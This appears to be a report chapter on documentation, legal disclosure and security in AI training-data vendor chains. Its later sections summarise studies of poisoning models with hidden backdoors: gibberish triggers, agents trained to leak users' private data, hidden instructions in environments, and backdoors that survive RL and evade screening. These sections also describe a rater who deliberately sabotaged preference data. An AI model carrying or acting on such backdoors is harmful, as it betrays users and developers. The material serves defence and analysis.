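A datasheet has seven sections: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The most important question for vendor chains is in the collection section, which covers who took part in collecting the data (such as students, crowdworkers or contractors) and how much they earned. If the data concerns people, the makers should also say whether they notified those people, quote the exact wording of any consent, and explain how people can withdraw it.

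Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions about facts, so a vendor can report what it paid without having to judge whether the pay was lawful.

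*Datasheets for Datasets* proposes questions meant to make people think about a dataset before and while they build it, and it opposes automating datasheets for that reason. Datasheets were not intended to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains. Others have since suggested additions, such as the security questions in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a more detailed form for data that crowdworkers label. Its five sections cover the task, the choice of annotators, the choice of platform, the analysis of results, and the dataset's release and upkeep. Developers who fill it in must give the exact instructions, name any pay standard they followed, describe how workers could report problems, and say whether workers can later withdraw their labels.

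Their worked example is an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets, which annotators rate for toxicity. The developer chooses annotators who have experienced online harassment, because they may be better at recognising it. It discards answers given too quickly, admits that some careless ones will remain, and assumes that these are randomly distributed. That assumption could easily fail in a vendor chain, as with the hurried subcontractor, whose careless comparisons all favoured the longer answer. The form also suits a developer that deals with the platform directly, but the laboratory in the example order doesn't know which platform the prime vendor used.

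### What workers want to know

Both forms are for the people who commission or build a dataset. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked what the people who label the data would want in such a document. They worked for two and a half years with two companies, which they call Alamo (in Buenos Aires) and Action Data (in Sofia). They conducted 33 interviews and ran five workshops in which workers and managers redesigned the companies' documents.

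One of Action Data's projects passed through a short vendor chain. Researchers at a Nordic university were building a system to raise an alarm if somebody fell into the water at a harbour. They sent thermal video to Action Data, which passed the labelling to a partner organisation in Syria. In one workshop, the researchers played the Syrian workers and listed what they would need to know, such as the types of label and how to handle difficult cases. The workers themselves then added two things the researchers had missed, their pay and the harm the data might do to the people in it and to those who had to look at it.

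Action Data's draft documents were meant for managers and clients, and were in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read. Software limitations also forced the workers to share accounts. They kept a shared spreadsheet of how many labels each had made, which anyone on the team could edit. An honest datasheet from the Syrian organisation would have had to rely on that spreadsheet to show who did what.

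Workers at both companies wanted to know who the client was, what product their labels would train and where the data came from. They also wanted a log showing who made each update to a project's documents and when. A shared log like this would have helped settle whether OpenAI had asked Sama for illegal images.

Managers decided which documents the workers could see, usually according to the client's wishes, and the two companies influenced whom the researchers could talk to. Workers can avoid these restrictions by documenting the chain themselves. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, members of a workers' union met online every week for seven months and pooled what they knew about the companies from experience. This method can uncover firms that a client would never list, but the members could only describe companies they had heard of.

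### A datasheet for the example order

Suppose that the laboratory in the example order decides to write a datasheet, and that it took the requests from its own users' chats. A shortened version might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the dataset exist? | To train a model that scores answers | Laboratory |
| What does it contain? | 1,000,000 comparisons, each with a request, two answers and a choice | Laboratory |
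| Did the people in the requests consent? | Users accepted the terms of service; nobody asked the other people they mentioned | Laboratory |
| What happened to the data before delivery? | The platform removed account codes; the prime vendor checked a sample and shuffled the rows | Platform and prime vendor |
| Who made the choices? | About 1,000 workers at 50 firms | Each subcontractor, for its own staff |
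| What did the workers earn? | 50 different answers | Each subcontractor |
| Which firm produced row 612,345? | Unknown | Nobody, from the records as they stand |
| Did the workers read both answers every time? | Unknown | Nobody |

The laboratory can fill in the first three rows itself and can get the fourth from two firms. To report pay, it needs replies from all 50 subcontractors, and its question would have to reach them through the prime vendor and the platform. Even if each subcontractor had a 95 per cent chance of replying, the chance that all 50 replied would be about 8 per cent.

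A single answer for the whole dataset could also be misleading. If 49 subcontractors pay $6 an hour and one pays $1, the average is $5.90, which hides the firm whose workers have most reason to rush. Fifty separate datasheets would reveal it, but the laboratory could use them to find bad comparisons only if each row in the file carried a code for its subcontractor.

The two unknown answers have different causes. The platform might have left the account codes in the file if it had read the questions before the work began. No firm recorded whether the workers read both answers in each comparison, and the workers won't remember by the time the laboratory asks. The platform could have measured how long each comparison stayed on the screen, but that would be weak evidence of reading.

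### How often people fill them in

Studies of public datasets suggest that questions about workers are among the least often answered. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four websites. The documentation covered previous uses of the data for 95 of them, but gave information about the people who collected it and their pay for only eight. Of the 38 datasets that concerned people, only two had any information about consent. The researchers read only each dataset's download page, so some missing answers may be in academic papers. Their results first appeared in 2023, and practice may have improved since.

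Other studies look at dataset cards, the shorter documents used on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 71.52 per cent of 6,758 datasets there had no card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 cards and found that 86.0 per cent of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

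The figure of 86 per cent is encouraging, but a section can contain text and still omit what a buyer cares about. Of the 321 cards that the 2023 study examined closely, only 18 per cent documented the source of the data.

The most recent evidence comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers on language technology reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. In a test on 41 hand-coded papers, the model agreed with the final human labels about as well as the human coders had agreed with each other.

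Reporting has improved. In papers from 2018 to 2021, 62.5 per cent of tasks came with no information about whether the annotators were paid, compared with 36.7 per cent in papers from 2022 to 2025. But over the whole period, the papers mentioned annotator training for only 18.7 per cent of tasks. They also reported less about people who judged a model's output than about people who helped to build a dataset. This is a bad sign for preference data, which also consists of judgements of model output.

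Kunilovskaya and colleagues also tested whether a checklist that the field's main conferences introduced in 2022 had improved reporting. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Reporting was already getting better before 2022, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Many other things changed in those years, so these results don't prove that the checklist had no effect.

All of these studies concern public datasets or published papers, which are prepared with outside readers in mind. Only a few customers read a vendor's private file. A large customer can demand better documentation than any conference reviewer can, but nobody outside the deal can check whether it did.

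### California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data, whether or not their vendors write datasheets. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), they must describe the data's sources, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

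The statute also requires developers to state whether they bought or licensed their datasets. It counts fine-tuning as training, so a laboratory that bought the example order could not leave it out just because it came after pretraining. But a high-level summary needs to include little more than the purchase and the source. If the laboratory named the prime vendor as the source, it would have disclosed everything it knew about the chain, and the 50 subcontractors would remain undisclosed.

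Somebody looking for their own work in a model's training data would have the same difficulty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She might learn the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it, which would give her somewhere to look, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

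xAI, which develops Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law is too vague and forces it to share valuable information without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models.

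In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker points out that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional, only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The law therefore remains in force, but it sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably have to punish breaches under its general unfair competition law.

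On appeal, California has defended the law as a way to inform the public. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the free-speech organisation supports the state and argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. A summary could help someone choose between two chatbots. The illustrator would need far more detail, and requiring more detail would strengthen xAI's complaint about trade secrets.

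Another Californian bill, AB 412, would go further and require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), published while lawmakers were considering the bill for the second year in a row, objects that this information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. The objection is strong for old web scrapes, whose compilers may never have recorded who owned each page. It is weaker for data a laboratory has yet to order, because the laboratory can require ownership records as a condition of purchase.

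### The EU's public summary

Similarly, under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's official template for the summary, issued in July 2025, covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

The template requires much more detail about scraped data than about purchased data. For scraped material, a large provider must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content they supplied. For private data, it must state whether it has licences from rights holders and for what types of content, such as text or images. The provider can describe other private datasets from third parties in general terms, unless their use is already public knowledge. The owner of a large website can therefore look for the site in the summary,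 but a worker or data subject could not recognise the example order from a general description of purchased text.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

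Descriptions laboratories published before California's law took effect show how little a summary can reveal about vendors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data the company generated itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

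Anthropic's list is slightly more informative because it separates labelling services from other third parties. A reader of OpenAI's list can't tell whether the human trainers were OpenAI's own staff or a vendor's. But neither company names a vendor or gives a quantity in these descriptions, and both lists would still be accurate if each company replaced all its vendors.

### What the documents can establish

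A datasheet records what its author believed, or wanted a buyer to believe, about how people made the data. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) makes a similar criticism of model cards, the equivalent documents for models, which developers write about their own products without any built-in check on the data's origin or integrity. Signed, machine-readable records address part of this problem.

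In a vendor chain, whoever writes the datasheet is often repeating someone else's claims. A subcontractor tells the platform that all its workers had a day's training, the platform tells the prime vendor, and the prime vendor puts it in the datasheet. If the claim is false, the prime vendor may still have written it in good faith. The subcontractor may also be mistaken, for instance if some of the workers it trained later rented out their accounts to others.

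A public summary can be accurate and still be too coarse to trace anything. It covers everything that went into a model, and the example order would be at most one line in it. An engineer who wanted to know who made choice 612,345 could learn only that the laboratory had bought preference data in 2026.

Datasheets and public summaries give people a written statement to enforce. If a prime vendor states in a datasheet attached to its contract that every worker earned at least $15 an hour, the laboratory can claim damages if payroll records show otherwise. A regulator could treat a false public summary as deception. But enforcement depends on someone obtaining evidence such as payroll records, and on the statement being specific enough to be proved false.

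Liability also gives authors a reason to be vague. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet may expose its author to legal risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found 913 tasks from 2022 to 2025 for which researchers reported that annotators were paid, but a third of these reports gave no figure. Those researchers may simply have thought the amount unimportant, but a vendor's lawyer would probably also prefer "workers received compensation" to an hourly rate. Questions that require a number, such as the lowest hourly rate at each subcontractor, make it harder to leave the amount out.

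Another reply is that documentation changes how people work, even if few outsiders read it. The study of Alamo and Action Data gives this some support. In 2019 Alamo mostly documented how many errors its workers made. After the researchers suggested explaining the background and purpose of the work, the company began writing a guide to each project, and some clients corrected and added to the guides. Action Data started recording its clients' instructions, partly to stop clients from later adding requirements that nobody had agreed to.

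The new documents also created extra work, most of it for Alamo's staff. One team leader wondered whom the documents were for, since the company was concentrating on what its clients wanted to see. Both companies had agreed to take part and were getting advice from the researchers, so their experience shows that documentation can change practice when somebody keeps pressing for it. If a laboratory simply added a form to a vendor's contract, the result would probably be closer to that of the 2022 conference checklist, which had no detectable effect on practice.

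The timing of the questions may matter as much as the pressure. Researchers typically complete a conference checklist when they submit a paper, after the annotation is finished. A subcontractor that knows from the start that it must report pay and training for each batch can record them as it works, but it may have to guess if it is first asked a month after delivery.

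## How poisoned data could enter through a vendor

Someone in a vendor chain could poison the data, which means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may just want a worse model, or may want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only under particular conditions, such as when a certain phrase (a trigger) appears in a request. A backdoored model acts normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor.

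### What each party can read and alter

Whether someone can poison an order depends mainly on their access, and being able to read data is different from being able to alter it. An employee may have permission to open a file but not to save changes, while a worker can decide a choice without seeing anybody else's. In the example order, if the laboratory supplied the requests and the answers, the access looks like this:

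| Party | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | About 1,000 comparisons, one at a time | Their own 1,000 choices |
| Subcontractor | Its 20,000 comparisons | All 20,000 choices, by instructing its staff |
| Worker platform | All 1,000,000 comparisons, with account codes | Any row, before passing the data on |
| Prime vendor | All 1,000,000 comparisons, without account codes | Any row, even after its own sample check |
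| Intruder at a vendor | Whatever the stolen login opens | The same material, but only if the login permits changes |
| Outsider on the web | Nothing in the order | Public pages that somebody may later scrape |

A prime vendor that rewrote the requests or answers would risk discovery, because the laboratory could compare them with its own copies. But the laboratory has no earlier copy of the choices, and it can't tell an altered choice from an unaltered one by looking at it.

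A worker's opportunity to poison a model also depends on the kind of data the vendor sells. Someone who compares answers can only choose one of two, while someone who writes demonstrations produces text for the model to imitate. A professional who builds an RL environment may write the task, the simulated files and the grader. The specialists who are hardest for laboratories to replace therefore have some of the best opportunities to poison a model.

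The platform hides the client's identity from workers, which gives the laboratory some protection because a worker who wants to harm one company's model can't tell which tasks are for that company. But the prime vendor's staff know who the client is, and an attacker willing to damage any widely used model doesn't need to know.

An attacker inside a vendor chain also has an advantage over an outsider on the web. Anthropic argues that the main difficulty for attackers is getting any material into a training set, not inserting a large number of examples. A scraper may never visit a poisoned web page, or a filter may discard it, but a vendor's file goes to a customer that has paid for it and intends to train on it.

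### How little poison a model needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption in the largest experiments of their kind up to then. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

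The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models in that half were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half came only in the two smaller sizes and were trained on either half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. These planted a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

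They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training for models of every size, whereas 100 documents did not work for any size. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the text, an attack that took 250 documents for the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 for the largest.

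The fine-tuning experiments used data closer to what vendors sell. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public fine-tuning service. In one version, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. For all three dataset sizes, it began to work more than 80 per cent of the time at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

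If these numbers held for purchased demonstrations, a single busy worker could write enough poisoned ones to compromise a model. Mixing that worker's output with other workers' would not help much, because clean examples barely dilute the effect. A random check of a few hundred rows in a large file would probably miss the poisoned demonstrations.

However, the experiments were limited to simple planted behaviours and to models that were small by current standards. The researchers also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that a laboratory gives a real product. Corrective training on 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training nearly removed it from Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

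That is reassuring, but the corrective examples showed the model answering German questions in English, which is nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour. A laboratory that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't target its corrections as precisely. Laboratories do train their models to refuse harmful requests in general, so they would probably have more success against a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests than against one that, for example, makes it favour a particular company.

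The study also assumes the attacker has access to the data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate, but say the feasibility of this is "less well studied". Their results show how little poison can be enough once it is in the data, but not how hard it is to get it past a vendor's recruiters and reviewers.

### Poisoned demonstrations and environments

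Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, came closer to modelling a vendor. They studied agents, which are models that act by using tools or websites. In one scenario, the attacker poses as a data provider and supplies records of an agent completing tasks, which a developer uses to fine-tune another agent. The poisoned records taught the new agent to send the user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

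The attack's success rate rose sharply with the number of poisoned records. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, with about 4,000 clean records, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 produced a leak about 1 per cent of the time, and 100 produced one 97 per cent of the time. In a web-browsing test with 45,000 records, the attack had some effect from 225 poisoned records and worked 99 per cent of the time with 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a customer who measured only performance would have found nothing wrong.

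In another scenario, the attacker poisons the data without access to the dataset. The developer has a strong model carry out tasks in an environment and records what it does, and the attacker hides instructions in one page or tool in that environment. The strong model sometimes obeys them, and the record of its mistake becomes training data for a smaller model. After training, the smaller model obeyed the same hidden instructions in 100 per cent of the shop tasks and 92 per cent of the web tasks, up from 17 and 41 per cent before training.

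This scenario matters for RL environments because laboratories keep successful attempts as demonstrations. Whoever builds an imitation of an office program decides what every message in it says, and hidden instructions in one could end up in the laboratory's records. But Boisvert and colleagues used public research benchmarks, not commercial products, and did not test an environment whose grader was built to give false scores.

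In one experiment, reinforcement learning failed to remove a backdoor that was already in an agent. Three rounds of practice on clean shop tasks raised the agent's success rate from 35 to 45 per cent, but the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The grader rewarded the agent for completing the task, which it could do while leaking a customer's details. A grader that checked for leaks might have done better, but its designer would have had to anticipate them.

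Screening the data didn't work well either. The researchers ran four publicly available safety models over the records. When the attacker had poisoned the records directly, the most sensitive of the four caught less than 8 per cent of the poisoned ones, and on the shop data it also flagged over half of the clean ones. Another model did much better on the web records poisoned through the environment, catching 69 per cent with no false alarms, but that would still have left more than 370 poisoned records, above the 225 at which the attack had started to work. The results are evidence against relying on off-the-shelf models like these, but they don't prove that a purpose-built screen would fail.

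### Data that improves a test score

Test scores are an obvious basis for a laboratory's decision about which vendor's data to buy. Mercor's September guide, for instance, reported how much its tasks had raised a model's score. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether an attacker could exploit this use of scores by supplying data that raises a model's score and also plants a backdoor.

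They tried five scenarios on three language tasks with two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. In some scenarios the attacker controlled the test itself. In the scenario most relevant to a vendor, the attacker supplied only the training data and the test was clean. Scores in that scenario rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the backdoor worked at least 92 per cent of the time. Across all 30 combinations of scenario, task and model, scores always rose and the backdoor worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time. The attacker poisoned 2 to 10 per cent of the source data, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues.

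Two common filters, one for strangely worded inputs and one for outputs to which the model assigns low probability, caught very few of the poisoned examples. Most of the poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering out unusually predictable examples might work better.

For two of the three tasks, clean data might have raised the scores just as much, because the comparison was with a model that had received no extra training. The researchers ran each combination once and did not test whether a developer would adopt the data. The study does show that a better score doesn't rule out a backdoor. If a laboratory tests a sample from a new vendor and its model improves, it has learned that the data is useful but very little about whether the data is safe.

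### An attacker with nothing but web pages

The outsider in the last row of the table has the least access, but may still do serious harm. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) assumes an attacker who can only put documents on the web and hope that they enter a pretraining set. The researchers trained three models from scratch, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. All training after pretraining used clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine.

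The backdoor survived, and when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the malicious command for 93 per cent of the test requests. The figure was 52 per cent for the middle-sized model and 13 per cent for the smallest. These figures count a request as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. That is a generous measure, though an agent with many users gives an attacker many tries. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to plant, the largest agent reached only about 10 per cent.

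Here, a share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked for 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Since 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, this suggests that more complicated behaviour takes many more poisoned documents, at least if it has to survive later training.

Hu and colleagues chose to attack pretraining partly because they considered the data for later training "usually privately curated and safe". That data is more private, but it can include an order that has passed through a prime vendor, a platform and 50 subcontractors, and the laboratory may be unable to name most of them. Whether the data is safe depends on how well those firms control access, which an outsider can't see.

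### Preference data and the rater who chose the worst answers

The experiments so far trained models to imitate text or actions. Poisoned preference data seems to be less effective. Wu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. The test scores still rose, but the backdoor worked at most 30 per cent of the time. The models had learned to prefer the answers that the attacker wanted, but often did not write them.

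Preference data can also be used to train a scoring model first, as it is for ChatGPT. According to Souly and colleagues' review of earlier research, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr investigated backdoors in 2023 that were planted by poisoning the comparisons from which the scoring model learns. The review also cites later tests in which attacks on preference data were feasible. So the 30 per cent success rate in one set of small models is not an upper limit. Even that rate is worrying, because an attacker who can repeat a request may need the backdoor to work only once.

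In the example order, a dishonest worker would also have to wait for suitable requests to appear, because workers only choose between answers and can't write a trigger into a request.

At least one person has tried to spoil preference data in a simpler way. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers wanted to sabotage the training, and at other times ignored the answers and chose at random. This is one anonymous person's account, and Cox does not name the employer, so the admission can't be tied to a particular vendor or laboratory. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

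That doubt is reasonable if the aim is only to make a model worse. In the example order, one saboteur among 1,000 workers controls 0.1 per cent of the choices. If honest workers pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, a saboteur who always picks the worse one lowers the figure for the whole file to 79.9 per cent. Asking three people about each comparison and taking the majority view helps further, though the laboratory would pay for three times as many choices. Three honest workers would be right about 90 per cent of the time, and two honest workers with one saboteur would still be right 64 per cent of the time.

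Quality checks should also catch the crudest sabotage. A vendor can mix in questions with known answers, and someone who always picked the worst answer would fail nearly all of them. Someone who did so in only one of every ten comparisons would be much harder to catch. On 20 test questions, they would average about 14 correct answers, compared with 16 for an honest colleague, and many honest people would score 14 by chance.

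These protections work best against people who act alone and give bad answers on every subject. A more careful attacker could answer honestly on nearly all subjects and dishonestly on one, which would hardly change the average or the test results. Majority voting also works only if the three voters are different people. Someone who controls dozens of accounts, as one of AlgorithmWatch's Kenyan contacts apparently did, could cast two of the three votes. A dishonest subcontractor could cast all three if the platform sent it every copy of the comparison.

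### The Mercor breach

The best-known security failure at a data vendor, the March 2026 breach at Mercor, began with LiteLLM, a free third-party library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which first compromised the security scanner Trivy and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then published two versions of the library containing malicious code.

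LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the two versions were released on 24 March and were available for about 40 minutes. The Next Web gives 27 March, but LiteLLM's own timeline is probably more reliable. The code collected passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud accounts. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), a clean version was available from 30 March.

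Mercor confirmed on 1 April that the attack had affected it. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes a statement in which Mercor said its security team had moved promptly to contain the incident and outside experts were helping it investigate. On 25 June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told workers that the investigation was complete and that the incident had affected their personal information. Mercor had found that the incident affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, as quoted in teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. It had no evidence of fraudulent use.

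Much of what people repeat about the Mercor breach comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have the company's data. Smalley reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, put the claim at up to four terabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

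The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It also reported that the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people may have been exposed. That is consistent with Mercor's account, since 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million.

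It is less clear what happened to the laboratories' material. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web adds that labelling instructions and the criteria for selecting data may have leaked. Mercor (2026) said that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms for the work. Mercor has an interest in saying so, but it had also shared findings with each customer, and they were well placed to object if the statement was wrong.

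Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, while OpenAI investigated the incident but did not stop its current projects. In June, Mercor said that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months, so Meta's pause was short if Meta was among them.

Nolan, Smalley and The Next Web all report that someone stole data, and none reports that anyone altered a training file. Stealing a file requires only permission to read it, while poisoning it requires permission to change it or a way to replace it before delivery. The malware collected database passwords, which sometimes let the user change data as well as read it, so an intruder at a vendor could in principle have gained the ability to alter data. The public accounts don't establish whether the intruders at Mercor had that ability.

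The lack of reports is also weaker evidence about poisoning than about theft, because Lapsus$ had to publicise the theft to make money from it, whereas someone who had altered a dataset would want to keep it secret. The thieves, or whoever bought the data from them, could use the stolen data in a later attack. Labelling instructions would help an attacker write poisoned examples that look like the real ones, and leaked identity documents might help them pose as a qualified contractor.

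Mercor says many customers run the work on their own platforms. If so, an intruder at Mercor could alter less, because workers' choices on those platforms would go directly to the laboratory and Mercor's systems would hold no file to change. This would not limit what a dishonest worker could alter.

In the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP altered a package that programmers trusted, and companies installed it without noticing. The package was public, so anyone could download and inspect it, and the bad versions were gone within 40 minutes. But only a handful of firms ever see a private file of preference comparisons, and they have no public version to compare it with.

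### Whether it has happened

None of these studies or news reports documents a backdoor that reached a commercial model through a data vendor. The researchers planted every backdoor themselves, nearly always in models they had trained for the purpose, and the contractor who chose bad answers was not trying to plant one. The evidence shows that small amounts of poison can work, that some insiders are willing to spoil data, and that intruders have got into a major vendor, but nobody has publicly shown all three in one case.

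This should reassure laboratories only slightly. An attacker would keep a successful backdoor secret, a laboratory that found one would have commercial reasons to do the same, and the vendor might never hear of it. But planting a useful backdoor is probably much harder in a large commercial model than in a small research model, because the attacker doesn't know how the laboratory will filter the data or what training will follow. Anyone with access to a vendor may also find it easier to sell the data than to poison it.

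Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits examining only a model's outputs can miss a narrow hidden loyalty to one person, so records of the training data matter. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data. But that advantage depends on what the defender can do after finding a poisoned example. An engineer who confirmed that row 612,345 was poisoned would next need to inspect everything from the same source, but the file as delivered doesn't identify that source.

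## What hashes, signatures and attestations can prove

Suppose the delivered file had named a source for row 612,345. The engineer who found it poisoned would still need to know whether the name was right. Cryptographic tools can help, but each supports only some of the claims that a vendor might make about a file:

| Claim | Tool that supports it | What one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file since a given moment | Cryptographic hash or hash tree | Whoever recorded the original hash |
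| A particular firm signed it | Digital signature | The list that links keys to firms, and the firm's care of its key |
| The laboratory trained on it | An observer's attestation, repeated training or a zero-knowledge proof | The observer, or the proof method and its software |
| The statement about its origin is true | None of these | Whoever made the statement |

A vendor could honestly call a file "cryptographically verified" after establishing only that nobody had changed it.

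### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but changing one choice in the file from A to B produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

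If a subcontractor sends the laboratory the hash of its 20,000 comparisons on Monday and the file arrives through the platform and the prime vendor on Friday, the laboratory can hash the file and compare the two hashes. A match means nobody altered the file on the way. It doesn't show what happened before Monday, so a file that the subcontractor poisoned before hashing it would also match.

A digital signature connects a file to a key. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Connecting the key to a firm takes another step. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity on Blockchain*, by Ali and Cassioli (2026), describes a system they built in which anybody can register a dataset's hash on a public blockchain. They point out that an entry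 proves only that some key holder registered it at a certain time, so a buyer has to learn the firm's real key elsewhere, such as from its website. In the example order, the laboratory doesn't know the subcontractors' names, so the platform would have to vouch for their keys.

### A hash tree for four batches

A single hash of the whole order would show that something had changed, but not where. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this by hashing the parts separately and then combining the hashes in pairs.

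If the prime vendor stops shuffling, each subcontractor's 20,000 rows stay together as a batch, and row 612,345 is in batch 31 (rows 600,001 to 620,000). The tree below covers batches 29 to 32 and follows a standard whose formulas appear on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents code libraries. H is SHA-256, B31 is the content of batch 31, and ‖ means "joined to".

- Each batch has a leaf: L29 = H(0 ‖ B29), L30 = H(0 ‖ B30), L31 = H(0 ‖ B31), L32 = H(0 ‖ B32).
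- Each pair of leaves has a node: N1 = H(1 ‖ L29 ‖ L30), N2 = H(1 ‖ L31 ‖ L32).
- The nodes combine into the root: R = H(1 ‖ N1 ‖ N2).

The 0 and 1 are markers that stop anyone from passing off a node as a batch.

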